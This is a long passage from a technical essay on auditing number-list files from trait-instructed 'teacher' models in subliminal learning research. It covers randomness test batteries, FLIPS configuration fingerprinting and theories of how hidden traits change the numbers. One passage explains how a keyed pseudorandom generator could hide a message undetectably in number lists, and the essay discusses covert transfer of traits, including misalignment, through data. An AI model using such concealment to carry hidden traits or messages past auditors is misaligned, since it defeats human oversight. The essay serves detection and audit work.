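The 100 digits contain 52 runs, compared with an expected 48.7, which gives p = 0.50. A model that avoids repeating digits, as GPT-3.5 does, would produce too many runs. Suppose an auditor converts each decimal digit to one bit, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9. A model that never repeats the previous digit, but otherwise chooses evenly, picks from nine digits at each step, five of which are in the other half. The bit therefore switches 55.6% of the time instead of 50%, and a sequence of about 540 digits has an even chance of failing the test at the 0.01 threshold.

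The serial test counts patterns of m bits. With ν standing for the number of times a pattern occurs, and the end of the stream joined to its beginning, it computes

ψ²ₘ = (2ᵐ/n) Σ ν² − n,  ∇ψ²ₘ = ψ²ₘ − ψ²ₘ₋₁.

If the stream is random, the difference ∇ψ²ₘ = ψ²ₘ − ψ²ₘ₋₁ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 2ᵐ⁻¹ degrees of freedom. ψ²ₘ alone does not, because overlapping patterns are not independent. In the first 100 binary digits of π, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 occur 32, 26, 26 and 16 times, which gives ψ²₂ = 5.28 and ψ²₁ = 2.56. The difference is 2.72, with a p-value of 0.26. NIST's approximate entropy test uses the same kind of counts and compares patterns of length m with those of length m + 1.

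The serial test can detect dependence between neighbouring bits and also favourite numbers, whose bit patterns occur too often, but it is poor at detecting mild favourites. Suppose a file holds 100,000 numbers from 0 to 1,023, each encoded in exactly ten bits, and one value appears twice as often as it should. At the 0.01 threshold, a chi-square test on the numbers themselves would detect this about 40% of the time. The serial test with m = 10 would detect it about 2% of the time, barely above its false-positive rate, because nine in ten of its overlapping windows straddle two numbers.

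The spectral test looks for cycles. It turns the bits into values xₖ of +1 and −1 and uses the discrete Fourier transform to measure how strongly they follow a cycle at each of n/2 frequencies:

Mⱼ = |Σₖ xₖ e^(−2πijk/n)|.

In a random stream, about 95% of these heights fall below the threshold √(n ln 20). If N₁ is the number that actually do, then

d = (N₁ − 0.95n/2) / √(n × 0.95 × 0.05/4),  p = erfc(|d|/√2).

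For π, 46 of the 50 heights are below the threshold, compared with an expected 47.5, which gives p = 0.17. A model that tends to alternate between high and low numbers could fail this test, because loose alternation raises the heights over a broad band of frequencies.

A perfectly regular cycle can still go undetected, because the test counts the peaks above a threshold but ignores their height. If every reply consists of ten 10-bit numbers, any pattern that restarts with each reply repeats every 100 bits. In a million bits, such a pattern affects at most 50 of the 500,000 frequencies. Even if all 50 exceeded the threshold, instead of the two or three expected by chance, the count would rise by less than half a standard deviation.

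### Turning numbers into bits

Even perfectly uniform numbers from 0 to 999 fail the NIST battery when each is written in ten bits. This is the obvious way to prepare an owl file, and it produces a million bits, the most that any NIST test requires.

Ten bits can represent 1,024 values, but the numbers use only the first 1,000. The top bit is 1 for the values 512 to 999, or 48.8% of the range. Over 100,000 numbers, the share of ones in a fair bit has a standard error of 0.158 percentage points, so the top bit's share is about 7.6 standard errors below half. The next four bits have the same shortfall, the two after that are 1 for 49.6% of values, and the last three are exactly fair.

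Over the whole stream, 49.32% of the bits are ones. The expected sum Sₙ is −13,600, which gives s = 13.6 and a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁴². The stream then fails the runs test as well, because NIST's procedure sets the p-value to zero, without counting runs, whenever the share of ones differs from half by 2/√n or more. For a million bits that limit is 0.2 percentage points, and the coding alone produces a difference of 0.68 percentage points.

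The bias also depends on the range. If a model writes only numbers from 100 to 999, as it may when a request mentions three digits, the top bit is 1 in 54.2% of cases, so the bias is toward 1 instead of 0.

One fair alternative keeps only the last three bits of each number. Since 1,000 is divisible by 8, the eight possible endings are equally common among uniform numbers. This yields 300,000 bits but ignores most of each number, so a preference for high values would go unnoticed. Another method splits the range into blocks whose sizes are powers of two, and codes each number by its position in its block:

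| Numbers | Block size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0–511 | 512 | 9 |
| 512–767 | 256 | 8 |
| 768–895 | 128 | 7 |
| 896–959 | 64 | 6 |
| 960–991 | 32 | 5 |
| 992–999 | 8 | 3 |

In the owl teacher's reply that began 654, 823, the first number would become 142 in eight bits (10001110) and the second would become 55 in seven (0110111). If the numbers are uniform, every position within a block is equally likely, so the bits are fair and independent. The average is 8.12 bits per number, or 812,000 bits for the file. The method discards which block each number came from, so an auditor should also check the block counts with a chi-square test.

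A third method reads the whole file as one integer in base 1,000 and converts it to base 2. This loses almost no information, but each number affects bits far along the stream, so a simple tendency such as avoiding repeats becomes very hard to detect.

Giving the program the text file as if it were raw bits is worse. In ASCII, every digit's eight bits begin with 0011, and the top bit of every comma and space is 0, so any list of numbers fails immediately.

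NIST reports that errors in the code that prepared the data have sometimes caused failures in its own testing. An auditor can check for such errors by generating numbers from 0 to 999 with a good generator, writing them in the same format as the model's replies, and running the whole procedure on them. If those numbers fail, the code that prepares the data is at fault.

### Joining separate replies

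The batteries are designed for one continuous stream, but an owl file consists of thousands of short lists. In a joined file of 10,000 ten-number replies, one in ten pairs of neighbouring numbers spans two replies. The model wrote those two numbers in answer to different requests, so the pair can't show how it continues a list. If the model avoids repeats, it also does so only within each reply.

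The first number of a reply can also differ from the others. In the lists that Blank and colleagues released, a shared random seed made the first numbers only about as varied as draws from 100 equally likely values. Two successive replies would then begin with the same number about 1% of the time, instead of 0.1%. If the other nine positions were uniform, a joined stream of 100,000 numbers would contain about 186 matches between numbers ten places apart, more than eight standard deviations above the roughly 100 expected in a random stream.

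To avoid such patterns, an auditor can count pairs only within replies, which leaves 90,000 pairs. For tests that need a stream, the auditor can build ten streams, one from the first number in each reply, one from the second, and so on. Each number in a stream then comes from a different reply, so the numbers should be nearly independent if the requests and random draws were. It also helps to shuffle the order of the replies and run the battery again, because any result that disappears depended on that order.

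### Many streams, many p-values

NIST recommends testing many streams from the same generator and combining the results of each test in two ways. The first looks at the share of streams that pass. At a threshold of 0.01, the share among m streams should lie within

0.99 ± 3√(0.99 × 0.01/m).

For 1,000 streams, the lower limit is 98.06%, so at least 981 must pass. For 100 streams, it is 96.02%, so at least 97 must pass.

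The second check uses the whole set of p-values. If the null hypothesis is true, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. NIST sorts the p-values of m streams into ten equal intervals, with Fᵢ of them in interval i, and computes

χ² = Σᵢ (Fᵢ − m/10)² / (m/10).

The chi-square test for uniform p-values has nine degrees of freedom, and the generator fails if the test's own p-value is below 0.0001. The test can detect a defect that doesn't lower the pass rate, such as p-values that cluster near 0.5 because the streams are too regular. It needs at least 55 streams.

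One owl file cannot provide 55 streams of a million bits, which would take about 550,000 replies. An auditor could cut the file into 55 pieces of about 18,000 bits each. These are long enough for the four tests above but too short for NIST's matrix rank test, which needs 38,912 bits, and Maurer's test of compressibility, which needs at least 387,840.

L'Ecuyer and Simard count a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ as a clear failure and repeat the test on fresh output when a p-value is merely suspicious. One generator in their study had a p-value of 0.00007 on a random-walk test. Five repeats gave 0.66, 0.86, 0.34, 0.10 and 0.22, so they attributed the first result to chance. An auditor who can still query the teacher model can also repeat suspicious tests, but one who has only the file of numbers can't get fresh output and has to choose the tests and a threshold corrected for multiple tests in advance.

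### The wrong null hypothesis

All of these batteries test whether the numbers are ideally random, and an auditor already knows that ordinary model output is not. The result says something about a trait only if it is more likely with the trait than without it. The relevant quantity is the ratio

P(fail | trait) / P(fail | no trait).

With a file of any useful size, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too. An auditor who thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden preference for owls should still put it at about 10% after the file fails. Collecting more data does not help, because it pushes both probabilities closer to 1.

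A file that fails with a much smaller p-value than another does not necessarily have a trait, because extreme p-values exaggerate small differences in the test statistic. On the frequency test, p-values of 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁵⁰ correspond to s = 13.4 and s = 15.0. If two files came from the same biased source with independent bits, their values of s would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. To tell whether two files differ, the auditor has to compare their statistics directly and allow for chance variation in both, which requires control data and a two-sample test.

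*FLIPS* comes closest to directly testing a battery on output from models with different dispositions. It applied NIST's tests to two-symbol sequences from 237 model configurations, some with a system prompt that assigned a conservative or liberal persona. The average pass rate was 74% when the symbols were 0 and 1, and 46% for other pairs, such as the words "car" and "sun", compared with the 99% expected of a random source. These averages combine configurations with and without personas, so they do not show the effect of a persona. The experiments also did not use number lists or a preference for an animal, so they do not show whether an owl file would pass more or fewer tests than its control.

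### If the file passes

A pass would be surprising, and the first thing to check would be the source of the numbers. If the file was converted correctly and contained plenty of data, the numbers might well have come from a model that ran code instead of generating them directly. The battery is useful for detecting this, but it doesn't show whether the numbers carry a hidden trait, such as a preference for owls.

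A pass also limits how large some biases are likely to be. With a million bits, the frequency test has an even chance of detecting a stream in which 50.13% of the bits are ones, so a stream that passes is unlikely to have a much larger overall imbalance. The limits are much looser for other kinds of structure, such as a slight preference for one number or a bias that changes with the request.

Cryptography sets a more fundamental limit. A pseudorandom generator G turns a short secret key K into a long stream, and cryptographers call it secure if every efficient test D has almost the same chance of answering "random" for its output as for a truly random stream U:

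|P(D(G(K)) = "random") − P(D(U) = "random")| ≈ 0.

More exactly, the difference has to shrink faster than 1 over any power of the key's length. No one has proved that such generators exist, but modern encryption relies on them, and L'Ecuyer and Simard found no clear failures in generators built from the cipher AES and the hash function SHA-1. Someone could use such a generator to hide a message in a list of numbers. Suppose it produces 639, 800 and 559 from the key. Adding the positions of the letters o, w and l in the alphabet (15, 23 and 12) gives 654, 823 and 571, the first three numbers of the owl teacher's reply. Anyone with the key can generate the original numbers again, subtract them and read "owl". Without the key, the three numbers in the reply could stand for any three letters, and if the generator is secure, no battery that finishes in a reasonable time can be expected to tell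 the list from random numbers.

This argument applies to deliberate concealment, and an ordinary owl teacher uses no key. The starting weights that teacher and student share resemble a key in a limited way, since a student with different starting weights usually does not pick up the trait. But the experiments don't show that the trait's mark is invisible to someone without those weights, and the numbers around it are plainly not pseudorandom. An auditor therefore has reason to look for the mark, using tests designed for it instead of a standard battery, which is unsuited to the task.

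## Using randomness statistics to recognise a model's settings

An auditor can learn almost nothing about a trait from whether a source passes a battery of randomness tests, but the test scores are more useful. They show how the source departs from randomness, and the auditor can compare them with the scores of known sources.

Suppose two streams of 1,000 bits come from different sources. In the first, 55% are ones and each bit is independent of the rest. The second has equal numbers of ones and zeros but switches between them 55% of the time. The first fails the frequency test and the second fails the runs test, both with a p-value of 0.0016. The share of ones and the switching rate are 0.55 and 0.495 in the first stream, and 0.50 and 0.55 in the second. If a new stream from one of these sources measures 0.54 and 0.50, it almost certainly came from the first source.

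The same approach can recognise people. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation* (2021), Schulz, Baier and colleagues asked 115 adults to dictate two sequences of 300 random digits, 40 minutes apart. They scored how often short patterns, and slight variations on them, occurred in each sequence. The scores separated pairs of sequences by the same person from pairs by different people with an AUC of 0.965. Preferences for single digits alone gave an AUC of 0.918. The patterns had no obvious meaning, since people did not measurably overuse the digits of their own birth dates or telephone numbers.

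The results are less convincing for sources that are close to random. In *A block cipher algorithm identification scheme*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2022) used the results of NIST's tests to try to predict which of five ciphers had encrypted a file. They were right up to 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but chance or a flaw in the procedure may explain this. They encrypted random data, and a cipher with a fixed key replaces each block of data with another. If the data were uniformly random, the output of all five ciphers should have been equally random.

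### How FLIPS works

*FLIPS* (Gurvan Richardeau and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) applies the idea to language models. It is meant for regulators who have audited a model under certain settings and later want to check, with few resources, that the deployed version still uses those settings. The researchers created 237 configurations of 30 open-weight models by varying the system prompt, the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. The 30 models include "abliterated" ones, which had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

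Each request asks for 500 symbols drawn uniformly at random from a set of two, such as 0 and 1 or "City" and "load", and includes an example of 30 symbols. A program converts the reply to bits and repeats the request if it finds fewer than 100. It then describes the sequence with 57 features:

- 31 NIST statistics, such as the share of ones, the number of runs and counts of short patterns
- 25 further statistics, most of which measure how each bit depends on the ones before it
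- the length of the sequence

The NIST statistics make up 54% of the classifier's 57 features and account for 54% of the total feature importance, so on average they were about as useful as the other features.

The classifier, XGBoost, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It learns from 300 sequences per configuration, first choosing the underlying model and then the settings. For each reply xᵢ it estimates the probability of every configuration k, and it combines n replies by adding logarithms:

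sₖ = Σᵢ log P(k | xᵢ).

The method selects the configuration with the highest total. A single reply that gives odds of 55 to 45 for one configuration over another is weak evidence, but 32 such replies combine to odds of about 600 to 1.

The method can work only if the model's output is less random than a fair source's. A fair source would give both symbols a probability of one half at every step, so the sequence would depend entirely on the random draws. A language model's probabilities depend on what it has already written, and they can favour one symbol. If the favoured symbol always had a probability of 90%, each draw would add only 0.47 bits of randomness, or about 235 bits over 500 symbols, compared with 500 bits from a fair source. The model's biases would account for the difference, and those biases change with its settings.

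### Recognising a known configuration

The method identified the right configuration 60.1% of the time with 8 replies, 76.6% with 32 and 82.6% with 64. Random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time, and identifying the model correctly but guessing its settings would be right about 13% of the time. Most of the information lay near the start of each sequence, since keeping only the first 100 bits reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 71.4% in a test on eight symbol pairs.

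The researchers compared FLIPS with LLMmap, an older tool that identifies models from their answers to eight text questions. LLMmap reached 33.4% accuracy after being retrained on the same 237 configurations. It used at most eight answers and 40 training samples per configuration, so it is fairer to compare its result with FLIPS's 60.1%, though FLIPS still had more training data in that case.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, released in November 2026. The abstract of *FLIPS* on the conference website still gives an accuracy of 96%, which was due to an error. Some NIST tests return no value when a sequence does not meet their requirements. The original code filled each gap with the average for that configuration, calculated from training and test sequences together, so the classifier could recognise a configuration by its filler values. When this error was corrected,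 the original method's accuracy with eight replies fell from 96.2% to 24.6%. An auditor who fills gaps in a suspect file and a control file with each file's own averages would make the same mistake.

The correction also removed an apparent link between poor randomness and easy identification. Configurations could be identified about as well from sequences of 0s and 1s as from sequences of other symbols, even though the 0s and 1s pass NIST's tests far more often. Across the 237 configurations, the rank correlation between the NIST score and the share of samples correctly identified was −0.06.

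### Settings that resemble traits

A system prompt that gives the model a persona is the setting in this experiment most similar to an instruction to love owls. The table shows recall, the share of samples from each configuration that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Configuration | Recall with 32 replies |
|---|---|
| Harmful system prompt | 86.2% |
| Conservative persona | 57.3% |
| Liberal persona | 55.0% |
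| Refusals removed | 75.4% |
| No system prompt, temperature 0.4 | 97.7% |
| No system prompt, temperature 1.0 | 71.5% |
| 4-bit weights, no system prompt, temperature 1.0 | 86.6% |
| 8-bit weights, no system prompt, temperature 1.0 | 60.7% |

The harmful prompt was the easiest system prompt to recognise, with a recall of 100% on two of the Qwen models. Its harmfulness may not be the reason, because the prompt is also long and strange. It instructs the model to act as an "evil trusted confidant" and prescribes a form for its answers, which could change the opening or length of a sequence regardless of the model's disposition.

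The two persona prompts are a closer parallel to the owl experiments. They tell the model that it is speaking with a conservative or a liberal person and should answer in keeping with that identity. They differ in a single word, much as "You love owls" differs from "You love cats". If the classifier always detected that one of the two prompts was present but chose between them at random, each would have a recall of 50%. The actual figures are slightly higher, so the classifier often recognises a fairly mild instruction from symbols unrelated to politics. Because the figures also include confusions with other configurations, they don't measure how well it separates the two personas.

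However, the classifier recognises one particular wording. To show that a conservative disposition produces a recognisable pattern of its own, the researchers would have to train the classifier on several conservative prompts and test it on a new one.

The models without refusals had no special prompt, so a change to a model's weights can also show up in its random symbols. But editing weights may disturb the output in ways unrelated to refusing. The chess experiment described earlier controlled for this by steering some teachers with random vectors. FLIPS did not include the equivalent control, which would be models with random edits of the same size.

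When the classifier is wrong, it usually has the right model and temperature but the wrong system prompt or precision. It predicted the wrong system prompt for 16.8% of samples, a quarter of the rate for random guessing. It predicted the wrong model 1% as often as random guessing would.

Auditors often have to work with number lists for subliminal learning that came from teachers running at a temperature of 1.0, where recognition is harder than at lower temperatures. If a model gives one symbol a probability of 90% at T = 1, the sampling formula raises this to 99.6% at T = 0.4, so the output reflects the model's habits with almost no noise.

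### When the source is not in the library

All these results assume that the configuration is one of the 237 the classifier has seen. A classifier of this kind always names a known configuration, even when none is correct. An auditor may need to know whether the source is one of the 237 at all, which is much harder to determine.

To test this, the researchers removed 23 configurations at random and trained the classifier on the other 214. They also built a detector for samples from configurations missing from the training data. To build it, they hid known configurations in turn and recorded features of the classifier's output, such as the gap between its first and second choices. The detector's AUC was 0.684. It flagged 41% of the samples from removed configurations, and 23% of its flags were correct.

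In 1,000 samples, about 96 would come from unseen configurations and the detector would flag 39 of them. It would also flag about 133 of the 904 samples from known configurations. If only one sample in a hundred were unseen and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct.

The result was weak mainly because the library contained a close match for most unseen configurations. The classifier assigned 91% of the samples from unseen configurations to a configuration that differed in only one setting. When the researchers also removed these close matches, the AUC rose to 0.85. A model instructed to have a hidden preference for owls also has a close match, the same model without the instruction, and an auditor cannot leave that one out of the library.

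An auditor who has been told where a file came from only needs to check whether that source produced it. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) tested this kind of verification on 165 commercially served models, using requests in four languages for one-word answers such as a random number, colour or city. The score was the average difference between two sources' answer frequencies, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With the threshold set so that false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, both error rates were 7.3%.

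Verification needs a trusted reference, and Bruckner's results show that the same model's answers can differ depending on which company serves it. Two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14, and answers from different models by 0.46. When two companies served the same model, their answers typically differed by 0.23. In 10 of 34 such comparisons, the difference was larger than the smallest 5% of differences between separate models. Companies may run different versions or precisions of a model under one name, so reference data from another provider could make a legitimate file look suspicious.

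### Applying the method to a found file

A FLIPS user can choose the requests, query the source as often as needed and use labelled examples of every candidate. Someone who has only a file of numbers may have none of these advantages.

In a FLIPS experiment, all configurations answer the same request for a given pair of symbols. In subliminal-learning experiments, such as those in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the teacher instead continues a list of numbers that changes from one request to the next, and the requests do not mention randomness. Differences between replies may therefore reflect the requests as much as the teacher. An auditor can compare the teacher's replies with a reference model's replies to the same requests, but only if the file includes those requests.

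The amount of data is a smaller problem, because a typical owl file contains a million bits, while thirty-two FLIPS replies contain about 16,000 at most. The auditor lacks labelled references but can make some if they know the base model and can run it: one file without a system prompt, one from a teacher told to love owls, one from a teacher told to love cats, and so on. The references would also have to match the teacher's temperature, and preferably the wording of its prompt. Even then, a classifier trained only on owls, cats and no preference would give one of those three labels to a file from a teacher told to love otters.

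If the auditor does not know which model wrote the file, the numbers may help to identify it. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 in a single reply. Their classifier identified the right model 92.7% of the time from one reply, and 97.1% from four. A simpler neural network that used only summary statistics, such as how often each number and last digit occurred, reached 91.3%. Accuracy fell to 50.3% with only the first 32 numbers of each reply, and an owl reply has ten at most, so an auditor would have to combine many replies. Meng and colleagues did not control system prompts or temperature, so some of the differences may come from settings and not from the models themselves.

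Identifying the base model would not reveal a trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) tried to detect one directly. They generated 30,000 replies from a Qwen2.5 teacher told to love pandas and compared them with control data. Both datasets had peaks at numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, distinguished trait sequences from control sequences with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They concluded that the two kinds of sequence were not meaningfully separable.

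That conclusion is fair for a single reply, but not for a whole file. If the true AUC is 0.53 and the scores are roughly normal, trait replies score about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average. With 10,000 independent replies in each file, the difference between the files' average scores would be about 7.5 standard errors. The 0.53 could be due to chance, depending on how many replies the classifier was tested on, and a real effect could still have a cause other than pandas.

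## Where a trait changes the numbers

The classifier trained on panda files scored close to chance on single replies. But files of this kind can change a student's preferences, so they must differ from control data in some way. A test will find the difference only if it examines the right feature, which could be how often single numbers occur, what order they come in, or how they depend on the request. Researchers have proposed several conflicting accounts of which feature a trait changes.

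### Why the distributions must differ

In the experiments, students trained on owl files name the owl far more often than students trained on control files, so the two kinds of file must come from different distributions of request-reply pairs. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) also point this out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. If the owl instruction left the probability of every reply unchanged, both kinds of file would be draws from the same distribution. Individual students would still vary by chance, but the two groups would name the owl equally often on average. We can't infer from this how large the difference is, or that counting numbers would reveal it.

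Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, put the argument in terms of a quantity they call the preference gap. For a request p and a reply r, it compares the reply's log-probability under the trait prompt with its average log-probability under K neutral prompts:

G(p, r) = log P(r | owl, p) − (1/K) Σₖ log P(r | neutralₖ, p).

When the owl teacher writes the replies, the average of log P(r | owl, p) − log P(r | neutralₖ, p) is by definition the KL divergence between the two distributions. The expected gap is therefore

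E[G] = (1/K) Σₖ KL(P_owl ‖ P_neutralₖ).

A KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the expected gap is positive whenever the owl prompt changes the replies at all.

The measured gap for owls is small. Liu and colleagues scored 40,000 lists from an owl teacher based on Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts about cats, dogs, tigers and whales as the neutral ones. The mean gap was 0.006 nats per token, and the middle half of the lists ranged from −0.004 to 0.015, so at least a quarter of the lists were less likely under the owl prompt than, on average, under the other animals' prompts. The mean gap was 0.092, about fifteen times as large, for a teacher with a malicious prompt compared with safety prompts, so a test that fails on owls might still work on a trait like that one.

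### Token entanglement

In 2025, Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that some numbers are linked to particular animals through the model's output layer. The model computes the score of token i as a dot product,

zᵢ = uᵢ · h,

where h is its internal state and uᵢ is the token's output vector. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens but h has only thousands of dimensions, so the output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. If the owl instruction shifts h by δ along the vector for "owl", the score of a number n changes by δ(uₙ · u_owl). A rise of 0.7 in the score doubles the number's probability relative to a token whose score stays the same.

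To find numbers linked to owls, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the numbers with the highest probability of appearing in place of "owl". One of them was 087. They then told the model to love the number 087, and "owl", which had a probability of 1% before, became one of its five most likely answers. Telling the model to love the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. Such prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7 in the original experiments. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and neither worked for bulls, dogs and lions.

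For most animals, the linked numbers also appeared more often in the animal's own training file than in the other animals' files. Zur and colleagues arranged these frequency ratios in a confusion matrix, with a row for each animal's linked numbers and a column for each file. The highest ratios tended to lie on the diagonal, so the counts often identified the right animal. They failed for some animals, including elephants, and students also tended not to pick up the preference for elephants. This targeted test uses only the counts of single numbers. Every file came from a teacher that loved some animal, so the result does not show that the counts can tell an owl file from one whose teacher had no trait.

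If improbable numbers carry the trait, removing them should weaken transfer. Zur and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 nano by letting the owl teacher write only tokens with a probability above 5%. The success rate fell from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that low-probability tokens contribute to the effect but do not fully explain it. The experiment may overstate their contribution. The threshold leaves fewer than 20 possible tokens at each position, so the filtered lists must be much less varied, which might itself weaken transfer.

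Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, so 087 has no output vector of its own. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, scored every digit in sequence in two Qwen models and did not find the positive association between animals and numbers seen with single-token numbers. Averaging the scores per token produced an association, but it disappeared after controlling for the number of digits. In Llama 3.1, the similarity of output vectors predicted behaviour less well at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. These experiments tested prompting with numbers, so they do not directly show what happens when a student model trains on numbers.

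The best causal evidence for entanglement comes from data other than sampled numbers. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students on a teacher's outputs after removing a favoured company or brand name from the training targets. The students' probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average. Making the name's output vector perpendicular to those of its closest neighbours almost eliminated the effect, while random edits of the same size did not. Here the student could learn from the probabilities of neighbouring words, which a file of sampled numbers does not contain.

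### Divergence tokens

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer needs neither entangled output vectors nor the random sampling of improbable tokens. Nief and colleagues' cat teacher, which always wrote its most likely token, is consistent with this. With such a teacher, the trait can change the numbers only where it changes which token is most likely, so a rise in a number's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% has no effect on the file.

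Schrodi and colleagues use the term "divergence tokens" for positions where teachers with different traits, given the same text so far, would choose different next tokens. For example, after the same request and the beginning "654, 8", an owl teacher might continue with 2 and a cat teacher with 5, although they agree at most other positions. Fine-tuning normally minimises the sum of −log p over every token in the reply, so the researchers could include only the divergence tokens in the sum, or leave them out. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, training on the divergence tokens alone preserved the transfer, and leaving them out mostly removed it.

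This may also explain why a student gains little from seeing the same lists many times. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* points out that repeating 10,000 examples adds no new divergence tokens.

Liu and colleagues found a similar concentration when they split each reply's preference gap into contributions from individual tokens. The five tokens with the largest contributions, positive or negative, made up on average 67% of the absolute total in 7,288 lists from an owl teacher and 71% in 7,404 lists from a malicious teacher. The owl lists have roughly 38 tokens each, about 30 of them digits. If all 30 digits contributed equally, five would make up 17% of the total. If the contributions varied like normally distributed noise, the largest five would make up about 37%. The gap is therefore more concentrated than noise alone would make it, though noise could account for part of the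 concentration.

Liu and colleagues present this as an explanation of divergence tokens, but they do not report how often the five tokens occur at positions where teachers with different biases would disagree. Because the shares use absolute values, they also include tokens that favour the neutral prompts.

If divergence tokens carry the trait, counting digits or numbers across the whole file is a poor way to find it. The owl teacher may be more likely to produce a 2 after "654, 8" and less likely to produce one elsewhere, and a total count adds these cases together.

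### Accidental links and weight noise

Hadley and Gultepe call a change in the numbers a semantic shift when it follows from the trait's meaning. A teacher model that loves cats might write more nines, for example, because people say cats have nine lives. An auditor might guess this kind of change from the trait, but nobody could predict a non-semantic shift that way, because it comes from accidental connections in the model's weights.

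They tried to tell the two apart by adding random noise to the weights:

W ← W + σ · std(W) · ε.

Here std(W) is the standard deviation of the entries of a weight matrix, and ε contains independent draws from a standard normal distribution. σ was 0.10 for Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, about as much noise as the models could take and still follow instructions. The same noisy copy served as both teacher and student. Over ten random seeds, the change in preference was 1.9 times as large with noise as without it in Gemma, and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This is evidence against the idea that meaningful associations carry the trait, because noise should have obscured them and weakened transfer.

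The result makes a purely semantic explanation unlikely, but it does not show that the noise made the numbers more distinctive. The student and teacher were both noisy, so the noise might instead have made the student easier to influence. Training clean and noisy students on files from the same teacher would not separate these explanations, because the students would no longer both share the teacher's weights. A more direct check would measure the preference gap in the teacher's output before and after adding noise.

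If the shift is non-semantic, similar traits don't have to change the numbers in similar ways. A tiger file might resemble an owl file more than a lion file. An auditor would then have to learn each trait's pattern from the model itself.

### How weak correlations add up

Another account starts from the probability of a whole reply. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, base it on an approximate regularity called log-linearity. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, give the derivation. It assumes that the log-probability of a reply r to a request p under a system prompt s is approximately a dot product of two vectors:

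log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩.

The vector φ(s) depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) only on the request and reply. Let φ(∅) be the vector for an empty system prompt, and let v = φ(owl) − φ(∅). The effect of the owl prompt on a reply is then

log P(r | p, owl) − log P(r | p) ≈ ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩.

For replies written by the owl teacher, this quantity is positive on average, because its average is a KL divergence.

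Fine-tuning without a system prompt raises the total log-probability of the n replies in the file:

Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | pᵢ) ≈ ⟨φ(∅), Σᵢ ψ(pᵢ, rᵢ)⟩.

If training mainly moves φ(∅) and leaves ψ almost unchanged, φ(∅) moves towards the sum of the ψ vectors. The component of that sum in the owl direction is proportional to Σᵢ ⟨v, ψ(pᵢ, rᵢ)⟩, the total effect of the owl prompt over all the replies. If the effect per reply has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the total over n replies is about nμ, with random variation of about σ√n. Suppose μ is one-twentieth of σ and the effects are roughly normal. A single reply then has a positive effect only 52% of the time, but the total for 10,000 replies is five standard deviations above zero. The student therefore behaves somewhat as if it had read the owl prompt.

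Liu and colleagues observed this kind of accumulation. Across 1,000 lists in Qwen, the correlation between a list's gap and its effect on the student's owl preference after one training step was only 0.09. They then sorted lists by gap into ten groups and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and the change in the student's owl preference was 0.84. Some of that increase comes from averaging over groups, which removes noise from any correlation.

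In a further experiment, researchers took number lists written by a cat-loving teacher, sorted them by how strongly they favoured owls, and divided them into six groups of 10,000. They then trained one Qwen student on each group. Students trained on the two groups that most favoured owls named owls in about 16% of answers, compared with 1.1% for the untrained model. The other four students did so in less than 1%. A dataset can therefore pass on a love of owls even if the teacher that wrote it did not love owls, so finding signs of a trait in the data does not establish that the teacher had it.

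The same idea works on ordinary text. The log-linear score measures how much more a model favors a preferred answer over a rejected one when it is given a trait prompt. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), training on the highest-scoring pairs increased sycophancy or misalignment in every student model tested, including models other than the one used to select the pairs.

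That fits the theory's assumption that different models have similar ψ vectors, but number lists fit it less well. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, students trained on another model's owl lists named owls in 0.8% to 2.1% of answers, compared with 6.8% to 29.3% for students trained on lists from the same model as themselves. The researchers trained each student on the lists it scored highest, so poor initial scores do not explain most of the difference.

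A positive score also does not guarantee transfer. When Python expressions replaced the numbers, the selected data had a mean gap of 0.144 per token, but students named owls less often than the untrained model did. With maths solutions, the gap was 0.002, and the rate at which students named owls rose to 18.7%.

### What shuffling removes

Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers in a teacher's file across all its replies. This kept the total count of each number but destroyed the order within each reply and the connection between the numbers and the request. Transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If students had learned the trait from the counts alone, the shuffled file should have worked about as well as the original.

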